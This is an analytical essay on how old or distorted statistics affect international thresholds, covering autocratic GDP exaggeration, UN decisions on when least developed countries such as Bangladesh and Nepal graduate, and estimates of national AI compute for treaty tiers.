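Some versions of the test gave weaker results. The gap was not statistically significant under a narrow, election-based definition of dictatorship. When Martinez used only changes within each country over time, the estimate for the most authoritarian governments fell to 1.22 and was less certain. The satellite data also have errors. Gibson, Jiang and colleagues found in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?* that the older satellite series, which Martinez also used, made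 typhoon damage in the Philippines look more than 50 percent larger than a newer series did. But their study compared municipalities, and blurred light matters less in national totals.

The result is also an average for a type of government, so it cannot prove that a particular country's figures are false. For China, Martinez cites some studies that found exaggerated growth and others that found no exaggeration, or even understatement.

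### When the incentive changes direction

Martinez also used the IDA line to study how governments respond when they have less aid to protect. Of 82 low-income countries that received IDA support at the start of the period, 27 crossed the line. Autocracies reported no more growth than democracies for a given increase in light when they were below the line, but they reported more once they were above it, and the gap widened over the following years.

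This fits the two incentives. An autocrat who stands to lose aid has a reason not to exaggerate income, and that reason weakens once the country has crossed the line. But reported income also determines when a country crosses, so a government that began exaggerating for some other reason would cross sooner, and the crossing could then look like the cause. The lack of a gap below the line shows only that autocracies and democracies reported alike, which is not evidence of understatement.

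Revisions do not seem to correct the exaggeration. Martinez repeated the test for 1992 to 2003 using the figures the Bank published each year from 2005 to 2017, and the gap stayed about the same. But Kerner and colleagues found that revisions removed the pattern near the loan threshold. The two studies cover different stages of revision. Even the newest figures in Martinez's comparison had been available for some time by 2005, while the printed *Atlas* figures used by Kerner and colleagues were close to first release. Governments' motives may also differ. Once the aid decisions for a year are over, a government gains little from hiding that year's income, but correcting exaggerated growth would damage its economic record.

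Outside scrutiny may do more to limit over-reporting. Martinez found no clear gap among the 48 countries that had joined the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a voluntary code on how governments produce and publish economic data. This is probably mostly because governments with something to hide can stay out. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares cities' ranks by reported GDP with their ranks by night-time light, a method that cannot detect exaggeration common to every city. Cities showed less sign of over-reporting when social media articles about their GDP contained specific figures, but articles without figures made no such difference.

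### Testing the margin against actual revisions

The table shows a test of the UN committee's 20 percent income margin. The test applies revisions of known size to an imaginary country whose income is at one of the two thresholds from the 2024 review, $1,088 for joining the list and $1,306 for leaving it. The named countries are used only for the size of their revisions, and most were not on the UN list.

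| Revision | Change in income per person | Income before | Income after | Crosses the whole margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, population up 8.6% | −7.9% | $1,306 | $1,203 | No |
| Namibia, population up 13.8% | −12.1% | $1,306 | $1,148 | No |
| Sudan, new exchange rate | −46% | $1,306 | $703 | Yes |
| Jordan, GDP up 9.9% | +9.9% | $1,088 | $1,196 | No |
| Cabo Verde, population down 12.8% | +14.7% | $1,088 | $1,248 | No |
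| American Samoa, population down 18.3% | +22.4% | $1,088 | $1,332 | Yes |
| Kenya, GDP up 25% | +25% | $1,088 | $1,360 | Yes |
| Ghana, GDP up 60% | +60% | $1,088 | $1,741 | Yes |
| Nigeria, GDP up 89% | +89% | $1,088 | $2,056 | Yes |

The margin is wide enough for revisions of 10 to 15 percent but not for the largest rebasings or exchange-rate corrections. It is also narrower than it sounds when measured as a fall, because a drop from $1,306 to $1,088 is only 16.7 percent.

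Exaggerated growth uses up the margin slowly. If true growth is 4 percent and a government reports 5.4 percent, its reported income will be about 14 percent too high after ten years and 20 percent too high after nearly fourteen. This assumes that the government overstates the value of output. If it instead understates inflation, real growth looks faster, but this does not raise national income in current prices, the starting point for the Atlas method.

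The margin does not protect against understatement. If a country's true income were $1,400 per person, its government would need to hide only about 7 percent of it to fall below the income threshold for leaving the list. This would not necessarily keep the country on the list, because it could still qualify to leave based on human assets and vulnerability.

### Why averaging often fails

How much a three-year average helps depends on how closely the errors in the three years are related. If the typical error in one year is s, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two years, the typical error of the three-year average is:

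s × √[ (1 + 2r) ÷ 3 ]

If each year's figure has a typical error of 10 percent and the errors are uncorrelated, the three-year average is typically off by about 5.8 percent. With a correlation of 0.9, it is off by 9.7 percent, and if all three years share the same error, it is off by the full 10 percent. Steady exaggeration, like an outdated census, produces errors close to this last case. In the example of 5.4 percent reported growth, averaging the eighth to tenth years would reduce the error only from about 14 to 13 percent.

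The World Bank's system has even less of this protection because, as Fantom and Serajuddin explain, the Atlas method averages only exchange rates. Any error in the latest year's national income therefore carries over in full to the figure the Bank uses to assign a country's income group.

Requiring a country to pass twice, like averaging, gives less protection against errors that the reviews share. Suppose a country's true income is exactly on the threshold and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors at two reviews are unrelated, the country passes both one time in four. If both reviews use the same faulty census, it passes both one time in two, the same as with a single review.

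## Case histories of UN reviews decided on old or disputed data

Averages and repeated reviews also cannot capture events too recent to appear in the data. The UN relies on the judgement of the Committee for Development Policy (CDP) and the General Assembly to account for these events. Between 2021 and 2026 they had to deal with a pandemic, a military takeover, an oil slump and doubts about Bangladesh's statistics. Later figures supported some of their decisions to wait. But the Assembly's reasons for giving Bangladesh and Nepal three more years in October 2026 had little to do with data.

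### The 2021 review

The committee met on 22 February 2021, about a year into the COVID-19 pandemic. Its income figures were averages for 2017 to 2019, so they predated the pandemic. Five countries were eligible for a graduation recommendation.

| Country | Income per person | HAI | EVI | Decision in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $1,827 | 75.4 | 27.2 | Recommended | Postponed from 2026 to 2029 |
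| Laos | $2,449 | 72.7 | 27.0 | Recommended | Graduated in November 2026 |
| Nepal | $1,027 | 75.0 | 24.7 | Recommended | Postponed from 2026 to 2029 |
| Myanmar | $1,263 | 73.6 | 24.3 | Deferred | Deferred again in 2024 |
| Timor-Leste | $1,867 | 69.7 | 38.7 | Deferred | Missed the HAI threshold in 2024 |
| *Threshold for leaving* | *$1,222 or more* | *66 or more* | *32 or less* | | |

Three days before the meeting, Third World Network, an advocacy group in Penang, Malaysia, called on the committee to postpone the review. *COVID-19* (Kanth 2021) summarises the group's briefing paper. The group argued that a decision without any 2020 data would prejudge the result. It cited forecasts that average income would fall in at least 43 of the 47 countries then on the list, and that their garment exports would shrink by 20 percent in 2020. It also doubted that the committee could fill the gap from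 other sources, because 96 percent of national statistical offices had partly or fully stopped collecting data face to face. If the committee went ahead, the group wanted it to add nine years to the usual three-year preparatory period, which would have put graduation in about 2033.

The group was right that the scores were out of date, but 2020 figures would hardly have changed the results for the three countries that the committee recommended. If Bangladesh's income was $1,827 per person in both 2018 and 2019, its 2020 income would have had to fall to $12 to pull the three-year average down to the threshold. Nepal had already failed on income, and it qualified on the other two criteria by wide margins. One bad year also has little effect on the vulnerability index, which measures export instability over 20 years. Of the five countries, Timor-Leste was the most exposed to a small change in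 the data, because it needed to pass on human assets and was less than 4 points above that threshold.

The committee went ahead with the review. In the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-third session* (2021), it described three ways in which it had taken the pandemic into account:

- It carried out a separate study of the pandemic's effects, which the Economic and Social Council had requested in 2020. The study found that most of the countries it was recommending had a low risk, if any, of falling back below the thresholds.
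- It consulted the governments and looked at its new supplementary indicators.
- It asked for a preparatory period of five years instead of three, and promised to consider in 2024 whether the countries needed another three.

These measures addressed Third World Network's main concern by separating whether a country qualified from when it could safely leave, but they were not a response to the group. The study was under way well before the group published its paper, and Kanth reports that in January a subgroup of the committee had already suggested five years for Bangladesh.

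The promised monitoring depended on governments reporting to the committee each year on their preparations. Of the four countries then preparing to leave the least developed country category, only Bhutan had sent a report. The committee called this monitoring ineffective, because governments had little reason to take part.

### What later figures showed

Bangladesh came through the pandemic much better than the group had feared. The United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*, a page that collects documents on the country, cites growth of 3.5 percent in 2020. At the 2024 review, Bangladesh's average income was $2,684, according to UN DESA (2025), the UN department that provides the committee's secretariat. That was 47 percent more than in 2021. Such a large rise in three years suggests that revisions contributed as well as growth. Nepal's average income rose by 27 percent, to $1,300, despite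 the damage to its tourism.

The old figures were much more misleading for Zambia, whose average income fell by 21 percent between the two reviews. The committee had warned in 2021 that some of the countries passing for the first time might not pass again, but nobody had to rely on that warning because Zambia failed its second review.

Myanmar's 2021 review is the clearest example of a crisis too recent to appear in the scores. Myanmar passed all three criteria, but the military had imposed a state of emergency on 1 February, three weeks before the committee met, and none of the data covered the period since. The committee said it had not been able to assess the damage, and it deferred its decision. If the rules had required it to decide on the scores alone, it would have recommended Myanmar for graduation in the month of the takeover.

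For Timor-Leste, the committee considered the country's prospects. Income was falling, the oil and gas fields in production were running out, and very high rates of stunting kept the human assets score only slightly above the threshold. The score did fall below the threshold in 2024, but this supports the committee's judgement less than it seems to, because the index had switched from school enrolment to completion. Uganda's score rose from 57.8 to 66.3 over the three years to 2024, and it is hard to believe that health and education there improved that fast. Timor-Leste's 4-point drop could also be largely a result of the new method.

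### Angola and Solomon Islands

Angola was due to leave the list in 2021 on the basis of its income alone. At that year's review its average income was $3,207, well above the $2,444 then required. But its HAI of 52.9 and EVI of 45.6 were both poor enough to meet the thresholds for joining the list.

Angola depended heavily on oil, and its income per person was already falling. In December 2020 the government asked to delay its graduation, citing low oil prices and the pandemic. Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms* reports that Angola appealed directly to the General Assembly, with help from Portugal. On 11 February 2021 the Assembly unanimously agreed to a three-year delay.

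By the 2024 review, Angola no longer qualified for graduation. Its average income had dropped by at least 18 percent, to less than $2,612, which is twice the 2024 graduation line. Angola would therefore have failed even if the committee had kept the old multiple of two for countries qualifying on income alone. The postponement prevented an irreversible mistake, because if Angola had left the category in 2021, it would have been too rich to meet the criteria for re-entry. The Assembly may not have foreseen this, since Angola was still 31 percent above the threshold in early 2021 and had based its request on a crisis, not on doubts about its eligibility.

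Solomon Islands got a three-year extension in 2023 after severe natural disasters and internal instability, according to LightCastle Partners. In 2021 its income was about 50 percent above the graduation threshold, and its HAI was 8 points above the threshold for that index. It had already negotiated duty-free access to the European Union and the United Kingdom to replace the access it would lose by graduating. But its vulnerability score of 45.1 was very high, and such a score is meant to indicate the risk of events like these disasters.

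### Bangladesh from 2018 to 2025

Bangladesh joined the list of least developed countries in 1975 and first met the criteria for leaving it in March 2018. After Bangladesh met them again in 2021, the General Assembly set its graduation for 24 November 2026, giving it two years more than the standard period to prepare.

Its margins grew at each later assessment:

| | 2021 review | 2024 review | 2026 assessment |
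|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,827 | $2,684 | $2,921 |
| Threshold | $1,222 | $1,306 | $1,346 |
| Income divided by threshold | 1.50 | 2.06 | 2.17 |
| HAI (66 or more to pass) | 75.4 | 77.5 | 79.4 |

In 2024 the committee reviewed the effects of the pandemic again, as it had promised. According to LightCastle Partners, the committee considered four shocks: the slow recovery from COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, tighter global credit and weak international trade. It concluded that Bangladesh did not need an extension.

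Serious doubts about the country's statistics emerged the same year. In July 2024, Bangladesh's central bank cut the published export figures by more than $10 billion after finding that the official export agency had counted some shipments more than once. An uprising then brought down the government. The interim government commissioned a white paper on the economy, which questioned whether growth had been as fast as the old government had reported.

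### Whether the disputed figures could have mattered

None of the known problems comes close to changing Bangladesh's result. Even if the export error had inflated national income by $15 billion, that would be less than $90 per person in a population of about 170 million. At the 2024 review, Bangladesh was $1,378 above the income threshold.

Years of exaggerated growth could inflate the income figure more. Suppose the government had reported 7 percent growth for 15 years and had overstated it by the 35 percent that Martinez estimated for the most authoritarian governments. True growth would then have been about 5.2 percent, and true income would be about $2,260 instead of the $2,921 in the 2026 assessment, still far above the $1,346 threshold. Bangladesh would fail on income only if its true income were less than half of what it reports.

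The export figures also feed into the vulnerability index (EVI). Bangladesh's EVI was 23.7 in the 2026 assessment, 8.3 points inside the limit. Export instability counts for one eighth of the index, so Bangladesh's score on that indicator would have to worsen by 66 points out of 100 for the index to reach the limit. Even if Bangladesh failed one criterion, it would still qualify for graduation. It would stop meeting the rules only if a very large error had been made in one figure or several figures were wrong at once.

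The committee almost certainly knew about the problem, because Debapriya Bhattacharya, the economist who led the work on the white paper, is one of its members.

### The request of February 2026

Bangladeshi exporters pressed for a delay to graduation throughout 2025. According to the Centre for Policy Dialogue (2026), a research institute in Dhaka, the interim government first favoured asking for one and then decided against it. In its annual report to the committee for 2025, Bangladesh confirmed that it met all three criteria and described progress towards graduating on time.

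An election changed Bangladesh's policy. bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports that the new government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked for a three-year extension the next day. The government used the crisis response process that the committee had proposed in 2021 for emergencies between reviews.

The government listed nine shocks, four of which the committee had already considered in 2024. LightCastle Partners describes the other five as conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea, uncertainty over trade rules for poor countries, newly reported irregularities in the banks, the change of government after the uprising, and a shortage of money for the 1.09 million Rohingya refugees in the country.

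The most serious of these got much worse only after the government had asked for three more years. War broke out in Iran on 28 February, ten days after the government wrote to the committee. The war threatened the supply of liquefied natural gas from Qatar, which provides 78 percent of Bangladesh's imports of the fuel, and it strengthened the government's case more than any other event.

### The committee's assessment

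The committee finished its crisis assessment of Bangladesh in May 2026. It confirmed, in line with the latest international forecasts, that the country was very unlikely to fall below any threshold soon, but it was concerned about the preparations for graduation. Growth had slowed from more than 7 percent to an estimated 4.1 percent in 2025, and the government was collecting too little tax to repair the banks. The share of bank loans in default reached 30.6 percent in December 2025 and 32.26 percent three months later.

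Bangladesh's state news agency, BSS, and a Dhaka newspaper gave different accounts of what the committee had recommended. BSS's *UN committee backs Bangladesh’s request for extension of LDC graduation period* (2026) presented the assessment as support for graduation in November 2029. Two days later, The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) reported that the committee did not support a three-year delay, and quoted its view that a shorter one seemed "more conducive for a sustainable graduation".

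The Financial Express was closer to the text, although the committee did not reject three years outright. The committee acknowledged that all five previous extensions had been for three years and that Bangladesh needed time to adjust its plans. But it also argued that a country that stays on the list keeps depending on trade preferences and delays the move to more productive, higher-value industries that graduation is supposed to encourage. The committee does not seem to have specified a length for the extension. Prothom Alo's figure of one to two years came from unnamed people involved in the process.

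The committee's chair, José Antonio Ocampo, told the Economic and Social Council on 10 June that an extension was appropriate "provided that Bangladesh advances significantly on domestic reforms", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Economic and Social Council*, 2026). In the assessment, the committee doubted that extra time would help without such reforms and said it would not support another extension.

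The quality of Bangladesh's statistics does not appear to have affected the assessment. None of the nine shocks is a problem with data, and neither Ocampo nor the press accounts of the assessment mention the export correction or the white paper's doubts about growth. The age of the figures mattered only slightly. The income average could not reflect a war that began in 2026, so the committee consulted forecasts and concluded that Bangladesh would still qualify.

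The official scores left out the condition of the banks and the tax system, which no criterion measures. More recent or more honestly reported figures for income, health and exports would not have filled that gap. The Daily Star's *LDC graduation* describes a separate UN report that found the country's readiness to graduate weak, though its eligibility was not in doubt.

### Nepal's request

In May 2026, Nepal also moved to delay its graduation from least developed country status. An official told The Kathmandu Post (*Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints*, 2026) that the government was worried about losing trade preferences and about tensions in West Asia. The official also cited pressure from Nepal's businesses and Bangladesh's own bid for a delay. The government estimated that it needed a delay of at least two to two and a half years.

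When Nepal's representative defended the request at the Council in July, the earliest reason he or she cited was the 2015 earthquake, which happened six years before the committee recommended the country for graduation. Two other reasons, a political upheaval in September 2025 and the Middle East crisis, were new since the last review. The crisis threatened the money that migrant workers send home. Nepal said that remittances and migrant employment sustain about a quarter of its economy.

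Nepal was asking for more time although its statistical case for graduating had grown stronger since the committee recommended it. Its income was below the threshold in 2021 and $6 short in 2024, but its representative told the Council that it now passed all three criteria, with income moderately above the threshold.

### How the General Assembly decided

Bangladesh and Nepal put a joint proposal to the Economic and Social Council in July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Bangladesh's representative told the Council that the committee had found an extension with a clear, time-bound plan appropriate, but did not mention the committee's preference for a shorter extension. The Council adopted the proposal without a vote.

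The European Union supported it with a reservation. Spain's representative, speaking for the EU, objected to a "rushed work schedule" and wanted time for proper analysis before the Assembly decided. The EU had a direct interest because it buys a large share of Bangladesh's exports. It lets graduates keep duty-free access for three years after they leave the list, so moving Bangladesh's graduation from 2026 to 2029 extends that access from 2029 to 2032.

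The General Assembly approved the extension on 29 October 2026, less than four weeks before the two countries were due to leave. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) calls the decision unanimous. France, Canada and Ireland, which spoke for the EU, supported it and urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister chaired the meeting as president of the Assembly. Nepal's ambassador had been elected president of the Economic and Social Council for the session that considered the request in July, according to IISD's *ECOSOC President Outlines 2026 Session Priorities for Delivering Better*. Both facts look awkward, but neither shows improper influence, since no country opposed the extension in either body.

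The reforms are not legally binding. As LightCastle Partners points out, Bangladesh faces no formal penalty if it fails to carry them out, and its eligibility still depends only on the three criteria. The committee can refuse to support another delay, but a government can appeal directly to the Assembly, as Angola did in 2020.

### Judgement or politics

One way to read these decisions is that discretion made up for what the figures left out. Myanmar's scores predated the military takeover, and Angola's income depended on an oil price that had already fallen. Both countries had good reason to stay on the list, and waiting kept them there. Bangladesh's scores did not cover the banking crisis or the war in Iran, and a badly timed loss of trade preferences could do lasting harm. The UN trade body UNCTAD has estimated that Bangladesh's exports would fall by 28 percent if it moved from its present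 European terms to the EU's standard scheme for developing countries. On this view, no index can settle the practical question of when a country should graduate, and countries that had met the thresholds on paper were right to ask for more time.

The other reading is that governments used the process to set aside results they did not like. Bangladesh reversed its position the day after a new government took office. The committee had already judged nearly half the shocks Bangladesh listed to be insufficient. Nepal asked for more time partly because Bangladesh had. The Assembly then gave both countries three years, although the committee had thought a shorter period better for Bangladesh and Nepal's government had estimated it might need only two. If all extensions so far have lasted three years, whatever the shock, their length probably reflects custom more than any assessment of need.

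The case of Laos makes the second reading more plausible. The committee recommended Laos for graduation in the same week as Bangladesh and Nepal, with the same five years to prepare, and warned in 2021 that it was at high risk of debt distress. Laos left the list on schedule in November 2026. The most obvious difference is that Bangladesh and Nepal asked for more time and Laos, as far as the record shows, did not.

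The evidence fits the first reading better for Myanmar and Angola, and the second better for the length of the extensions in 2026. It is harder to say whether Bangladesh should have had any extension. The committee, which had no trade preferences of its own to protect, thought it should, on condition of reforms. But the Assembly granted the extension before anyone could know whether the government would carry them out.

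A handful of cases cannot establish how well discretion works in general. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Bangladesh if it had graduated in 2026, and a comparison with Laos will not show this, because the two economies differ in size, debt and exports. If Bangladesh is in better shape by 2029, the extension may not be the reason, because the reforms or a recovery in world trade might have come anyway. The known cases are also mostly requests that succeeded. Judging whether the UN grants extensions on their merits would also require knowing which requests it turned down and which governments in similar trouble never asked.

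## Measurements of AI compute and how fast they go out of date

In the UN's cases, income averages two or three years old were still good enough for most countries, because few countries' incomes change much in that time. The computing power used for AI, or compute, changes far more, with the world total doubling about every nine months. If a state has kept pace, a year-old count shows less than half of what it now has. The public estimates also come mostly from private researchers, who piece them together from company accounts and news reports.

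### What there is to count

A treaty could measure a state's installed AI chips, its large data centres, or the training compute of its largest models, meaning the number of operations that went into training each one. A state can score high on one of these and low on another, because training compute also depends on time:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

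The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that peak, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and 10,000 take about 290 days. A state with few chips can therefore train the same model as a state with many if it is willing to wait longer.

Chips also differ in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the H100-equivalent in its *AI Chip Owners* database. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

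Counting chips alone would miss much of the growth in computing power. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that the supplier Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power it shipped doubled, because more of the chips were newer models.

### Estimates from chip sales

Epoch AI uses chip designers' reported revenue, analysts' research and news reports to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. It runs a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and publishes the median with a range that contains 90 percent of the results. In its production data, that range is much wider for some chips than for others.

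| Chip and quarter | Estimated units | Range | Range relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, third quarter of 2024 | 791,332 | 675,899 to 930,021 | −15% to +18% |
| Google TPU v6e, third quarter of 2024 | 40,118 | 16,353 to 72,160 | −59% to +80% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, first quarter of 2024 | 12,500 | 6,250 to 25,000 | −50% to +100% |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia, first quarter of 2024 | 250,000 | None given | – |

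Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its range too literally. The compute total for a state that relies on Chinese-made chips would therefore be less certain than the total for one that buys from Nvidia. Epoch AI also recalculates old quarters. It generated its Nvidia estimates for 2022 in January 2026, so a published figure can change years later, as GDP figures do.

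It can be clear which of two owners has more compute even when their estimated ranges overlap. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated every large buyer's holdings, and the larger buyer still has more. The same would be true of two states that buy from the same supplier.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimated then that the total had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

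The newest estimate shows slower growth. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

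Quarterly sales add to the total. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, and the two rates are now close. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that total capacity grew 2.6× in a year, doubling every 8.7 months, while the world's capacity for inference (running finished models) grew 4.6×. Li's inference measure covers AI agents and accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. The relevant growth rate would therefore be different for a treaty concerned with how many AI agents a state can run than for one concerned with raw operations.

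Estimates based on sales can also count chips before they are running. Suppliers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months, so its totals include some chips that are not yet in use.

### A survey of AI supercomputers

The most detailed academic survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), uses public information on about 500 individual systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. It includes systems that had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time they opened. The information comes mainly from company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models.

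The survey covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems much better than company ones. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth.

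| March 2025 | 16-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |
| United States divided by China | 4.8 | 7.7 |

The American lead over China in AI compute is either about five times or almost eight, depending only on the arithmetic precision used to compare chips. The H100-equivalents use the lowest precision that each chip supports, down to 8-bit, and more of China's chips presumably lack fast 8-bit arithmetic. A treaty would have to specify the precision, or governments would argue for whichever suited them.

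Because of the missing systems, Pilz and colleagues think the true national totals are likely 5 to 10 times higher. They consider each country's share more reliable, at about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. But China's share rose to about 40 percent in early 2022 before falling again, and they could not tell whether the change was real or caused by low coverage.

The survey and the sales estimates roughly agree. The three totals in the table add up to about 1 million H100-equivalents, which implies 5 to 10 million worldwide once the missing systems are included. If that doubled in the following nine months, the world had 10 to 20 million at the end of 2025. The Decoder's figure of 15 million is in the middle of that range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues used chip production and sales estimates to work out the survey's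 coverage.

Their forecast is already out of date. They extended the trend and expected the leading system to have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Epoch AI puts a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle at roughly 700,000. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder keeps changing too. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the largest site was by then SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

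### Which state a chip belongs to

Measurements of compute need a distinction like the one between GDP and GNI, because a chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a customer in a third.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different sets of chips, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and some chips in the United States belong to other owners.

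It is harder to trace who uses compute. *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Chinese companies can also rent capacity outside China. A treaty that counted compute by location could place a small state in a high tier because it hosts one foreign data centre, even if the state controls none of the work done there. Counting by ownership could keep a state in a low tier even if its developers use a lot of compute, as long as they rent it all abroad.

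Sources also differ in how they assign AI models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the location of the main organisation behind it. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* splits a model's training compute equally among all the countries involved. A model built jointly by an American and a French laboratory would count entirely for one country under the first method and half for each under the second.

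Some owners also hide their chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership data. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total, so a record without these chips would have shown about 1.3 million instead of about 2 million. Across the range of estimates, the true total would be between 1.2 and 2.2 times the recorded one.

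Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the two countries' customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently.

### The staleness formula

The error in an old figure depends on its age and on how fast the quantity grows:

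true level ÷ recorded level = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The lag is the time since the date the figure describes. The table uses the latest growth rate for each kind of compute. For training compute, it uses Epoch AI's estimate that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Lag | Training compute of leading models (doubles in 5.2 months) | Largest data centre (7 months) | AI chips worldwide (9 months) | Income growing 5% a year (14 years) |
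|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.02 times |
| 12 months | 5.0 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 1.05 times |
| 18 months | 11.2 times | 5.9 times | 4.0 times | 1.08 times |

If income grows 5 percent a year, it is about 8 percent above its recorded level after 18 months. The number of H100-equivalents doubles every nine months, so it quadruples in that time. Compute is 20 percent above its recorded level after 2.4 months, while income takes 3.7 years to get there.

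Measurement errors can also be expressed in months of growth. The recorded total for China left out smuggled chips, and the true total was about 1.5 times as large, which is equivalent to a lag of just over five months. If the true value is at the edge of an Nvidia estimate's 90 percent range, the estimate is off by about two months.

Researchers publish their figures quickly by the standards of national accounts, but some growth has already happened by the time they do.

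| Estimate | Latest date covered | Published | Growth in between, at a nine-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's shipments | End of September 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 9% |
| Survey by Pilz and colleagues | 1 March 2025 | April 2025 | About 15% |
| Smuggling to China | End of 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 36% |

By December 2026, the country totals in the survey were 21 months old. A state whose compute had grown at the same rate as the world's would by then have had five times as much as the survey recorded. The world total, 15 million in January 2026, would have grown to about 35 million.

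A treaty body could use the formula to update old figures only if it knew the growth rate. It would have to multiply an 18-month-old figure by 4.0 if the doubling time were nine months, but by 5.9 if it were seven. Using the 2023 growth rate of about sixfold a year to update a figure through 2024 would have overshot by a factor of 2.4.

The formula also works better for the world than for a single state, because national compute grows in jumps. The New Carlisle data centre alone has more capacity than the survey found in the entire European Union in March 2025, even after multiplying the EU's figure by ten to account for systems the survey missed. If a company opened such a site in a state with little compute, the state's last recorded figure would be far too low, however recent it was.

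A state's share of world compute generally goes out of date more slowly than its amount of compute. If every state's compute grew at the same rate, an old survey would still give the correct shares and ranking. The methods differ, but the American share was about 75 percent in the March 2025 survey and 72 percent in Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, even though the world total had multiplied in between. A tier defined as a share of world compute would need less frequent updates than one defined as a number of chips. Old shares would be least reliable for a state whose compute was growing much faster than the rest.

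### Errors in estimates of training compute

Training compute is the hardest of the three quantities for outsiders to measure. They might know roughly how many chips a company has, but they have to guess how many it used for one model, for how long and how efficiently. The estimate multiplies those three guesses, so if each is 30 percent too high, the result is about 2.2 times the true figure.

In a rare check on such estimates, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that public figures for the company's training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published data on its own models the month before.

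Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that disclosing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for the same reason, so outsiders can't tell whether estimates for their models are also too high.

Anthropic's total covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty tier based on a state's largest model would depend on those exceptions.

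An overestimate of training compute makes a state look more advanced than it is, while an old figure makes it look less advanced. Suppose researchers credit a state's largest model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it used 10²⁶. If the state's compute grew fivefold a year, the recorded figure would be too high for the first 12 months and too low after that. A treaty body might therefore not know whether an old compute figure is too high or too low, whereas the World Bank knows that an old income figure for a growing economy is probably too low.

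### Why a fixed line comes to stand for more capability

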